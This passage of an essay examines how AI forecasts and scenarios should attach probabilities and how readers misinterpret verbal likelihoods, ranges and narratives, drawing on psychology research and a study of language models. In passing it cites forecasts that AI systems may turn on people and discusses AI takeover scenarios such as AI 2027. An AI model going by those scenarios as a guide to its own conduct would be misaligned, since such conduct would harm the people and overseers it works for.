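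Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show who is right about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy based on squared errors.

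The number is as high as a trillion mostly because the two forecasters are given different events. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will make, so the argument holds for tiny probabilities, but it barely applies to a forecaster who gives a scenario 20% or 50%.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus but was giving a personal view. Hickman mainly argues that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks, and Hickman asks which range of risks they mean.

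Hickman also describes Metaculus's forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. While newspapers contradicted one another, the site's combined probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows what a number can add to a vague debate. But this was a geopolitical forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records are invaluable for such forecasts, which can draw on similar past events and can often be checked within months.

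Another of Hickman's examples supports the case for numbers, though Hickman probably didn't intend it to. Someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only "extremely unlikely" instead of giving numbers.

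Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing for an unprecedented event with a tiny probability and no date when anyone can check the forecast. Most AI scenarios cover the next five or ten years and depend on questions such as whether AI can replace programmers or whether governments reach an agreement. Forecasters still rely heavily on judgement, but they can extend existing trends and will find out whether they were right.

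A rough probability may be enough to guide a decision, even about extinction. If a precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, both of the tournament's medians are high enough to justify it. If the threshold is 1%, only one group's median is high enough, and a policymaker would have to explain why they trusted one group more than the other.

### What the authors of AI scenarios publish

The Centre for Future Generations decided not to give its AI scenarios likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that might lead there. To build the scenarios, its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers,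 the researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which they later refined into the published set. The UK government used a similar method for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

The researchers left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said they did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing a plan, but it means readers can't estimate how likely misuse is from how often the scenarios include it.

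The Centre gave its readers one clue about likelihood. In its fastest scenario, AI scores 1.21 by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic also used. The Centre noted that this was also the median forecast on Metaculus. A reader who assumed that the middle scenario was the most likely would therefore have expected a lower score for that year than the forecasters did.

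AI Futures Project called Plan A, the slowdown it recommended in *AI 2040* (July 2026), "plausible enough to aim for", but gave no probability for it in the announcement. In the story, the slowdown comes from an agreement between the US and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, reported that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Rodriguez and Cox don't explain how far events could depart from the plan and still count as "something like it", or whether the range reflects disagreement among the authors.

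A plan with a 10% chance of adoption may still be the best one to recommend. Publishing that probability could lower it, because officials who hear "5%" may decide not to pursue the plan. Someone deciding whether to support Plan A needs to know how likely a good outcome is with the plan and without it. Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead, and thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. These estimates cover different outcomes, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are more relevant to the decision than the 5–20% figure.

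The 5–20% does matter to readers of the group's timelines, which assume no deliberate slowdown.

### When "best matches" becomes "will happen"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for numbers about scenarios, but its first report of the results described those numbers incorrectly. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's and, with occasional human help, unload a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

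The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But the experts were judging which scenario would best match the general level of progress, and they couldn't answer "none of them." One of the report's authors told Bouchard that a future slower than the slow scenario would count as slow, and one faster than the rapid scenario as rapid.

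In an invented example, a forecaster gives the slow scenario a 30% chance of being the best match, the moderate one 50% and the rapid one 20%. Each scenario's description makes 12 claims. When a description is the best match, each of its claims has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, so all 12 are true in about 7% of those cases.

| Scenario | Chance that it is the best match | Chance that every claim is true |
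|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 2.1% |
| Moderate | 50% | 3.4% |
| Rapid | 20% | 1.4% |
| None of them | not an option | 93.1% |

"A 30% chance of the slow scenario" would fairly summarize the first column but overstate the second almost fifteenfold. A reader who sees the 30% beside a description of robots unloading dishwashers will probably take it as the chance of such robots, which neither column gives.

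Best-match figures also depend on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose 12 of the slow scenario's 30 percentage points come from futures in which AI barely improves, because no other scenario on the list is closer to those futures. If the survey adds a "stagnation" scenario, the slow scenario drops to 18%, even though the forecaster's views haven't changed.

Bouchard originally objected that LEAP had no such option. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the minimum and suspected that starting from it would pull people towards faster answers. The report's author replied that some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. The author also argued that adding scenarios would lengthen the survey and make the answers worse. Bouchard pointed out that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from a single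 version. The author agreed that the results should include the words "best matching".

### When the question is about the panel

A separate problem was that the institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was to be the best match. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

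In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal worked through the example of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. That expert would give different answers to three questions that sound alike:

- How likely is rapid progress? The answer is 23%.
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? The expert thinks this has a 90% chance if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.
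- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? The expert thinks 49 of 57 panellists will choose it if progress is rapid and 11 will if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 panellists, which is 35%.

The institute asked about the share of the panel. Its report noted in a footnote that the question was about the panel's choice, but presented the answers in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

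The expert in this example expects the share of the panel choosing "rapid" to be either 86% or 19%. The best answer is 35% only because the institute scores forecasts by squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible results. If it scored them by the size of the error, the best answer would be 11 panellists, or about a fifth of the panel. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, where this question alone took up three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

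Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption might answer 100%, because an eruption is more likely than not and the volcanologists will all agree about what happened. If answers are scored by squared error, however, the best answer is 51%. The institute's method therefore recovers the probability if the panel will be unanimous and correct and the respondents know to give an average. A panel would come close to being unanimous and correct about a volcanic eruption, but not about the "general level of AI progress".

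This makes the 23% very hard to interpret. If an expert expected the panel to behave as in titotal's example, an answer of 23% would imply about a 6% chance of rapid progress. If the expert expected 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% when it isn't, the same answer would imply a 20% chance. If the expert misread the question as asking for their own probability, the answer would mean a 23% chance.

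By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute still defended asking about the panel, because its votes can be counted even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Such disagreement would make a direct probability impossible to score. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings.

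Titotal accepted that the other findings stood and that some questions need answers that can be scored, but still wanted to know what the experts themselves believed. Titotal proposed asking each expert for their own probabilities first, and then for a prediction of how the panel would vote. This is a better design, because readers get the probabilities they were looking for and the institute still gets a forecast it can score. It also shows whether an expert who expects few votes for "rapid" doubts that progress will be rapid or distrusts the panel's judgment.

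### Building a set that can carry probabilities

Authors who only want to test plans can leave out probabilities, but they should say why they included each scenario and which ones they consider much less likely than the others. Otherwise readers will probably weight the scenarios equally or treat one of them as the expected future.

Authors who give probabilities should attach them to broad outcomes and use each story as an example of one outcome. Here is an invented set of outcomes and probabilities for the end of 2030, in which "limits" means binding national limits on training AI.

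| Outcome at the end of 2030 | Story | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An automated coder exists; neither the US nor China has limits | "Race" | 45% |
| No automated coder exists; neither country has limits | "Plateau" | 30% |
| Both countries have limits, with or without an automated coder | "Treaty" | 10% |
| Anything else, such as limits in only one country | none | 15% |

The outcomes have to exclude one another, so that every possible future belongs in exactly one row. "Arms race" and "Loss of control" fail this test because both could happen. The easiest way to separate outcomes is to define them by the answers to a few dated yes-or-no questions, as the Centre for Future Generations did at the start of its work. If outcomes can overlap, like the AI goals in the supplement to *AI 2027*, forecasters should warn readers that the probabilities may add up to more than 100%.

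The set also needs a row for outcomes that none of the stories cover. In this example that row gets 15%, more than "Treaty", which suggests that the authors should write another story, about limits in only one country. Without the row, they would have to spread that 15% over the three stories, and each would look more likely than they believe it is.

The probabilities have to add up to 100%, and forecasters should say which possibilities that 100% covers. If the forecast assumed that neither country would impose limits, only the first two rows would remain, and "Race" would rise from 45% to 60%.

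A group that combines its members' probabilities by taking the median for each outcome can accidentally end up with a total other than 100%. Suppose one author gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a second gives them 20%, 60% and 20%, and a third gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 30%, 30% and 20%, which add up to only 80%. The averages are about 37%, 33% and 30%, which add up to 100%. The group should publish the averages, or rescale the medians and say that it did.

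The caption should make clear that the number belongs to the outcome and not to the story:

> We think there is about a 45% chance that by the end of 2030 AI can replace a company's programmers and neither the US nor China limits AI training. "Race" describes one way this could happen, and its details are much less likely.

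## What readers take from words, ranges and stories

A careful caption helps only if readers understand it as the forecaster meant it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people read climate reports, intelligence assessments and election forecasts. They have rarely tested how people read AI forecasts, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### Telling people a date for AI

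UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the closest test, a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said which policies they supported.

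The date made little difference. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. The three dated versions (2026, 2030 and 2060) together raised concern about unemployment slightly, but only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible. On its own, this is weak evidence that the date mattered, because a significant effect in one group but not the others doesn't show that the groups differed.

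This should discourage anyone who hopes that an early date will alarm the public. But each group read a single year with no probability, range or story attached. Nobody seems to have tested how readers interpret a median, an 80% interval or a scenario about AI. There is room for confusion, since *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people who give a timeline mean the median, while a commenter usually meant the mode.

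Readers also have their own idea of what experts believe. In their survey on subjective experience in AI, Dreksler and colleagues asked people to guess the other respondents' forecasts. Members of the public typically guessed that the AI researchers saw a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, and the researchers guessed the same about their colleagues. The researchers' actual median was 25%. The public also typically guessed that the researchers' forecasts would reach a 50% chance by 2035, but the actual year was 2050. Someone who expects experts to give such forecasts could be relieved by one that its author considers alarming.

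### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Experts tend to prefer giving probabilities in words, while the people who receive them would rather have numbers. In one study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) gives some likely reasons for experts' preference: words take less effort, experts doubt that readers can cope with numbers, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong.

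People assign different probabilities to the same word. "Possible" is the most ambiguous of the common ones, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which people read a phrase from the IPCC's scale as a higher probability when the outcome was severe. A forecaster who calls both human extinction and a slump in AI investment "unlikely" may therefore convey two different probabilities.

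Many organisations have tried to solve this with an official table that matches words to probabilities. NATO's intelligence analysts use "likely" for 60–90%, "even chance" for 40–60% and "unlikely" for 10–40%. The IPCC has a similar scale, and in 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested it on sentences from IPCC reports. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some had no guidance, some could consult the IPCC's table at any time, and others saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]".

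People who saw the number in the sentence agreed with the IPCC's meanings more often than the other two groups did. Their answers also clustered less towards the middle of the scale, and they gave narrower ranges. Budescu and colleagues later found the same advantage in 24 countries and 17 languages, and another team found it with the scale that American intelligence agencies use.

Mandel and Irwin tested whether a probability word still affects readers when a numeric range accompanies it. They showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans NATO's table, then an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report gave the analyst's forecast as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the matching range, or as both. These are the results for the people who saw the full table.

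| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate inside NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average overlap of the reader's range with NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimate of exactly 50% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

The word added nothing to the range. Among people who saw only the word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, close to 50%, although everyone had just seen a table that put the two words on opposite sides of 50%. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many people answered 50% because they had no idea. About 11% of the word-only group gave roughly 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate, as if they couldn't turn the word into a number.

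The wording of the forecast may have made this worse. It read "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and a puzzled reader might well have repeated the half because it was the only quantity given. A forecast that didn't include such a quantity would perhaps do better than 40%. But the advantage of numbers remained when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

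The table made surprisingly little difference. Participants could look at it again before answering, and slightly more than half did. Looking again helped those who had only the word, but they still did worse than people who had the range in front of them. Some of the word-only participants saw a version of the table that listed the words in order without numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of word-only participants whose table included numbers, although the overlap with NATO's ranges was 33% rather than 40%.

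Even when the range was printed, nearly a third of the people who read "a 60% - 90% chance" gave a best estimate outside it. Some of them were probably inattentive, but forecasters should expect some of their own readers to be inattentive too.

One experiment suggests that putting a word beside a number can mislead readers. In that 2016 study, on the side effects of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it much more when the text also called the side effect "common". But some participants in the greenhouse gas study thought the IPCC's phrases had value and suggested printing the numbers next to them. Forecasters who like such words can keep them, but the number has to be in the same sentence, not just in a key at the back of the report.

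Readers learn little about AI timelines from a word such as "likely", even if they know the range NATO's table assigns to it. The forecaster in the earlier example, with a median of 5 years and σ = 1, gives a 60% chance of arrival within 6.4 years and a 90% chance within 18. Under NATO's table, that forecaster could correctly say "AGI will likely arrive by then" about any date between the two.

### How language models read the same words

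An AI model that summarises a forecast may turn its numbers into words, and a model that answers questions about the summary may turn those words back into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

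The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. So when a model writes "unlikely", the word may stand for a higher probability than the reader infers. There was weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

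Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points and the small model Llama 3 8B by almost 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Newer models may do better, since the larger models in the study generally did. But converting a number to a word and back loses information even when the model is consistent, because it has a limited number of words to choose from.

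Earlier research that Petridis and colleagues describe found that a model assigns a higher probability to a speaker's "likely" when the model itself rates the statement as probable than when it rates it as improbable, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A model that rates a 2027 date as improbable might therefore report a forecaster's "likely" as a lower probability than the forecaster meant. Giving the model a number to copy is a simple precaution.

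### What people imagine inside a range

A numerical range doesn't tell readers where in the range the outcome will probably fall, even though it looks precise. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies on what people assume about this and found that their assumptions varied a lot. More numerate people were more likely to picture something like a bell curve, with the middle values most probable. It made no difference whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for a probability.

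The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study by the same team that asked participants how probability was spread across a range. About as many thought every value was equally probable as thought the central values were more probable, and a small group thought the extremes were more probable. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level to the range reduced both the share who thought every value was equally probable and the share who thought the extremes were more probable.

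These researchers treat the bell curve as roughly the correct reading, which it often is for measurements. For an AI timeline, both the bell curve and the flat reading are wrong. The forecaster in the running example has an 80% interval from 1.4 to 18 years. Suppose three readers all understand that there is a 10% chance of arrival before this range and a 10% chance after it, but each imagines the probability spread differently within it.

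| Shape the reader imagines | Median | Chance of arrival within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, as the forecaster meant | 5 years | 50% |
| Flat | 9.7 years | 27% |
| Bell curve | 9.7 years | 23% |

Someone who sees only the interval could easily estimate the chance of early arrival at half its forecast value. A more statistically sophisticated reader who assumes a bell curve does slightly worse, because a bell curve puts even less probability near the early end. Printing the median with the range should help, because it shows that half the probability lies in the first 3.6 years of an interval almost 17 years long. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as the experiments did not test lopsided forecasts of dates.

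Even expert readers may interpret the same range differently. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that all values in a range were almost equally likely, the opposite of what Dieckmann and colleagues had found. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain the conflict.

Some readers who are given a range take one end of it as the correct figure. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water most likely gave people a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that about half the respondents thought the highest figure was the correct one. The experiment doesn't show whether they chose it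 because it was more frightening or because it was bigger. With an AI timeline, readers drawn to the more frightening end would choose the earliest date, while readers drawn to the bigger number would choose the latest.

What people want to be true also affects which end of a range they choose. *Seeing what you want to see* summarises two studies in which readers' motives and worldviews affected the shape of the distribution they saw in an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. This supports Ord's suspicion that ministers will take whichever end of a range suits them, and it suggests that stating how the probability is spread across the range would make that harder.

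*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people feel a narrow range conveys more knowledge than a wide one, although the wide range is more likely to contain the outcome. A forecaster who gives 2027 to 2029 can seem better informed than one who gives 2027 to 2050, when the only difference may be that the second is more honest. Stating the probability that each range covers makes the comparison fairer. If the first range covers 30% and the second 80%, the two forecasters may agree completely.

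### When people misread the band

Readers may not notice how wide a forecast's range is. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool predicted how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent. One version showed the forecast as a dark line. Another added a lighter band showing the 95% interval, with a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

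The staff easily found the days when they needed to change the schedule. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrong ones, they averaged at least 0.94 with every version. But they averaged 0.38 when Rollwagen and colleagues asked for the days with the least uncertain forecast of demand, and 0.31 for the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences. Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. One picked a day because "the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there".

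The note did not fix this. A third version let people compare last month's forecasts with what had happened, but the scores were 0.28 and 0.50, so it didn't help consistently either. Sixteen people are too few for exact figures, and users of some other charts have read intervals correctly without any explanation. Still, these were experienced professionals reading forecasts about the kind of work done on their own wards, and a newspaper reader seeing a range of AI dates for the first time has less experience to draw on.

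The band also made the staff less sure of their decisions, with average confidence falling from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. The drop probably reflects confusion, since the staff mostly hadn't understood the band, though lower confidence can be a sensible response when people understand that a forecast is uncertain. Several also couldn't see what to do with the information, but one suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Forecasters who publish a range could similarly suggest what to do about its early end.

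### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts fear that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read news-style reports of figures such as the unemployment rate. The reports expressed the uncertainty in different ways or left it out.

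People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the report expressed the uncertainty in words. The University of Cambridge, where the team worked, said the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving its range, as in an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9%" followed by the lower and upper values. Readers can't tell from a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure" how large the uncertainty is, and they may assume the worst.

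This is encouraging for forecasters who want to publish a range, with two reservations. Unemployment is a measurement of the present, not a forecast, and its range was a fraction of a percentage point wide, while Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence was 168 years wide. Readers may accept a small margin of error in a measurement but still conclude from a very wide range that the forecaster knows nothing.

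Readers may also draw conclusions about a forecaster's character. Research summarised in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* found that when experts gave a range for a risk, people most often gave social explanations for it, chiefly the experts' self-interest or incompetence. Readers can easily suspect AI forecasters of self-interest, because many have worked for AI companies or campaign for regulation. Lifland had a similar worry when he hesitated to print that the timelines forecast relied on intuitive judgement. The experiments partly support his worry, since that disclaimer was a caveat in words. They also suggest that the disclaimer would be better if it included how far the forecast might move and why.

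### Chances mistaken for quantities

Single probabilities can also mislead readers, and the clearest evidence comes from research on election forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans an invented forecast for a Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, which ranged from 45% to 55%, some saw the chance of winning, which ranged from 13% to 87%, and others saw both.

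People who saw a forecast that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who saw an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. Of the people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share. The reverse mistake, treating the vote share as the chance of winning, was much rarer. People think about elections in votes, so they seem to convert the less familiar chance of winning into a vote share.

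Participants' estimates of the candidate's chance of winning were too close to 50%. Those told that the chance was 87% put it at about 70%, and those told that the candidate would get 55% of the vote put it at about 60%. Many apparently weren't distinguishing vote share from the chance of winning, since 38% of all participants gave the same number for both. There is still a good reason to move towards 50%, because election forecasters often underestimate their errors.

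The two formats don't convey quite the same information, although Westwood and colleagues present them as much the same. In their formulas, the 2-point margin of error applies to the average of 20 polls, while the 87% uses the much larger scatter between individual polls. If a candidate's final share were really known to within 2 points of 55%, victory would be practically certain. People who saw the margin therefore had good reason to be confident, yet showing it had no effect on how certain they were. Many readers evidently skip a margin of error.

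In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. A vote cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Players voted less as the stated chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting was 3.4% lower when a team's chance was 20 points above 50%, and 6.9% lower when it was 40 points above. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect. The result did not depend on how good the players were with numbers.

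A 90% forecast for AI won't necessarily make people give up on influencing it. A voter can work out that one ballot won't matter in a lopsided race, but someone who hears that AI will probably take their job has more reason to act than before. The confusion between a chance and a quantity is more likely to carry over to AI forecasts, because much of what people forecast about AI is itself a percentage. A reader could easily mistake "a 40% chance that AI can automate coding by 2028" for "AI will automate 40% of coding by 2028". The Forecasting Research Institute made the reverse mistake when it reported a predicted share of its panel as a probability.

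Westwood and colleagues mention that people often misunderstand "an 85% chance" of a one-off event, but do better when told that a candidate would win 850 of 1,000 repeated elections. Nobody can repeat the arrival of AGI, but a forecaster can write that it arrives by 2028 in 40 of 100 possible futures. This wording makes it hard to mistake the probability for a share of something else, such as lines of code.

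### Why a longer story can seem more likely

In the summer of 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a test to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

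Tversky and Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. A break in relations is hard to picture without a cause, and an invasion supplies one. The added detail makes a better story, and people judge a story's probability partly by how good it is. The result matters for AI scenarios because the participants were forecasters and the added event was a cause. Scenario writers spend most of their time adding causes.

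Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so their answers can't be due to the misreading that critics of similar experiments have described. People who see "suspension" listed next to "invasion and suspension" may reasonably take the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

A better objection is that the longer version taught the forecasters something. Perhaps the group that gave 0.14% had not thought of Poland, so their figure was too low because it left out the most plausible route to a break. The experiment shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which was closer to a sensible figure. Kokotajlo and colleagues could likewise say that *AI 2027* teaches its readers something. A reader who gives AI takeover a higher probability after finishing it may have been swayed by a good story, or may have learned of a path they had overlooked. One way to check is to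 ask the reader afterwards for other routes to takeover, and for routes that avoid it.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25% did. Counting men makes it obvious that the second group is part of the first, which is another reason to describe forecasts as a number of possible futures out of 100.

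### Imagining and explaining an event

A story can make an event seem more likely without adding any information. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's history and explain why the patient might later have done something specific, such as commit suicide. Explaining the event made them rate it as more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

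The effect can extend to behaviour. In the early 1980s, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter visited homeowners in Arizona. They described the benefits of cable television to some and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered a subscription, about 20% of those who had heard the description signed up, compared with about 47% of those who had imagined the benefits.

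But imagining an event doesn't always make it seem likelier. In 1985 Cialdini and other colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. People apparently treat difficulty in imagining an event as evidence that it is unlikely.

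In *AI 2027*, a committee vote or the theft of a model is easy to picture, since readers have seen such things in films. An AI that reasons in long strings of numbers and acquires goals by accident is much harder to picture. If the disease result carries over, the story may make espionage seem too likely and misalignment too unlikely, whatever its authors believe. This is speculative, but a simple survey of readers before and after they read the story could test it.

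### A number next to a narrative

The obvious correction is to print a probability beside the story. Nathan Dieckmann, Slovic and Ellen Peters tested something close to this in 2009. According to slides from Decision Research, 58 people read three invented intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. Each forecast had a narrative from an intelligence report, a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries and $50 million in damage, and a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%.

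The stated probability made little difference to how likely the attack seemed to the less numerate half of the readers, although the highest figure was ten times the lowest. Their judgements depended more on their opinion of the narrative. More numerate readers used the number. Dieckmann concluded in a doctoral dissertation that explicit estimates may not be useful to every reader, particularly when a narrative supports them.

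With only 58 readers, the size of the effect is uncertain. Of these readers, 91% were graduate students, so even the less numerate ones were probably better with numbers than the average person. A note that gives *AI 2027*'s date a 20% chance will inform only some readers. To reach the rest, the story itself has to include the probability, for example in a chapter that shows AI progress stalling and says that the authors find this about as likely as the original timeline.

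Some reactions also have causes other than a misjudged probability. *The narrative bias revisited* lists other parts of a sense of risk, including how severe the loss would be, how people feel about it and how much control they think they have. Someone who is more frightened after reading about a biological weapon may think it just as likely as before but better understand its consequences.

### Reading more than one scenario

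If a story makes its outcome seem more likely to a reader, a second story with a different outcome should weaken that effect. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained more than one possible outcome were less biased towards the one they had explained first. The alternative had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the exact opposite of the first outcome.

Presenting several scenarios can also change how uncertain readers are, though not always in the direction the author wants. Paul Schoemaker, who studies scenario planning in business, reported in 1993 that people generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. When the scenarios were too extreme, the ranges could become narrower, probably because people dismissed the extreme stories and became more confident in their original view. A set of AI scenarios that runs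 from total stagnation to superintelligence next month might therefore leave readers more confident in a middle outcome than a less extreme set would.

People who give wider ranges don't necessarily feel less confident. In experiments that Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek published in 1996, people who read conflicting scenarios gave wider ranges than people who read none, but also felt more confident in their forecasts. The extra material seems to have felt like knowledge. A forecaster who wants to know whether a set of scenarios has worked should ask readers for their 10th and 90th percentiles, because asking how sure they feel could give the opposite answer.

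Scenarios also have to differ on a question to make readers less certain about it. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow the same events up to October 2027. The endings may well make readers less certain about whether AI turns out badly, but they give no reason to doubt the shared timeline.

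## Writing the title, the summary and the chart

Far more people see the title of a forecast than read the forecast. Reporters and bloggers pass on the title, a sentence from the summary and perhaps a chart, and usually omit the footnotes. A forecaster who wants readers to know about the uncertainty has to include it in those three places.

### The dispute over the name "AI 2027"

When *AI 2027* came out, the year in its title was earlier than any of its authors' medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder, the event that drives the story. Kokotajlo gave it nearly a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the other authors gave it at least 20%.

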